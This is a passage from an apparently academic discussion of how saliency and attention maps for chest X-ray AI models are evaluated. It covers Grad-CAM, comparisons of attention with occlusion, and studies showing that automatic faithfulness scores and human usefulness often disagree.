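One reason is that the map and the class score partly contain the same information. DenseNet-121 averages each channel $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and combines the averages with weights $w_k$, so the class score can be rearranged as

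$$S_c = b + \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The expression in the last brackets is the class activation map. For such a network, Grad-CAM reproduces this map up to a constant factor, before setting negative values to zero. The class score is the average of the map plus a constant, so a brighter map does not independently confirm a confident diagnosis, and only the location of the bright areas adds information.

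The test used that location only crudely. DenseNet-121's maps nearly always emphasised the chest, for right and wrong findings alike, so $E$ was unlikely to tell them apart. A radiologist could notice that a map marks the wrong part of a lung, but $E$ can't detect that error.

### Agreement with the expert and faithfulness to the model

Overlap between a saliency map and a radiologist's marking measures agreement with the radiologist. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow, a faithful map would have no overlap with the marking. Conversely, a map may highlight a lesion merely because of the structure of the image, as Poolpol and colleagues warn.

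Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared attention with occlusion in vision-language models that read chest X-rays. For each image, an occlusion map showed how much hiding each of 256 patches changed the model's answer, and an attention map showed how much weight the model gave each patch when forming that answer. For three versions of MedGemma, the rank correlations between the two maps ranged from −0.05 to −0.17. On a second data set they were slightly positive, at about 0.05 to 0.06. Attention therefore gave almost no indication of which patches changed the answer when hidden.

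Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its map could hardly explain its answers.

Occlusion is an imperfect benchmark because it can miss evidence that neighbouring patches share. The contrast with ordinary X-ray classifiers, which Sadanandan and Behzadan describe as passing where the vision-language models fail, is also weaker than they suggest. Grad-CAM on one of the classifiers, a DenseNet, placed only 20.9% of its attribution inside the radiologists' markings, compared with 21.4% for the best vision-language result. The published correlations with occlusion cover only the vision-language models.

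A more direct experiment covered the region that a radiologist had marked and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. For CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, covering the marked region had a clearly larger effect on one data set but not a detectably larger one on another. Unlike comparing a heatmap with the radiologist's marking, this experiment shows whether the model uses the marked region.

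### Whether better test scores mean more help

If automatic tests measured usefulness, the methods that score best should help people most. Baer and colleagues review three studies that looked for this pattern in images:

- Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people and an AI classified images together. People often succeeded despite badly placed heatmaps, probably because they could recognise the pictures themselves.
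- Colin and colleagues (2022) found no clear link between correctness scores and people's ability to predict a model. On some data sets, the methods with better scores helped *less*.
- Kares and colleagues compared three saliency methods on ImageNet and found that automatic scores, people's opinions and people's performance disagreed about which was best.

The Hyderabad study found a similar split. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped more with the marked regions, but the two participating radiologists rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap may be more useful to someone who also needs to examine the tissue around an abnormality. By contrast, Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Wollek and colleagues in which attention-based maps did well on quantitative tests and radiologists also considered them useful.

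These comparisons can't show that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. The methods also differ in sharpness, smoothness and complexity, and Baer and colleagues note that the differences in automatic scores were often small. People could easily get more help from a readable map than from a speckled one that is slightly more faithful. To separate these effects, researchers would need images on which they can vary a map's correctness without changing its appearance. Data sets with planted features would be a natural place to start.
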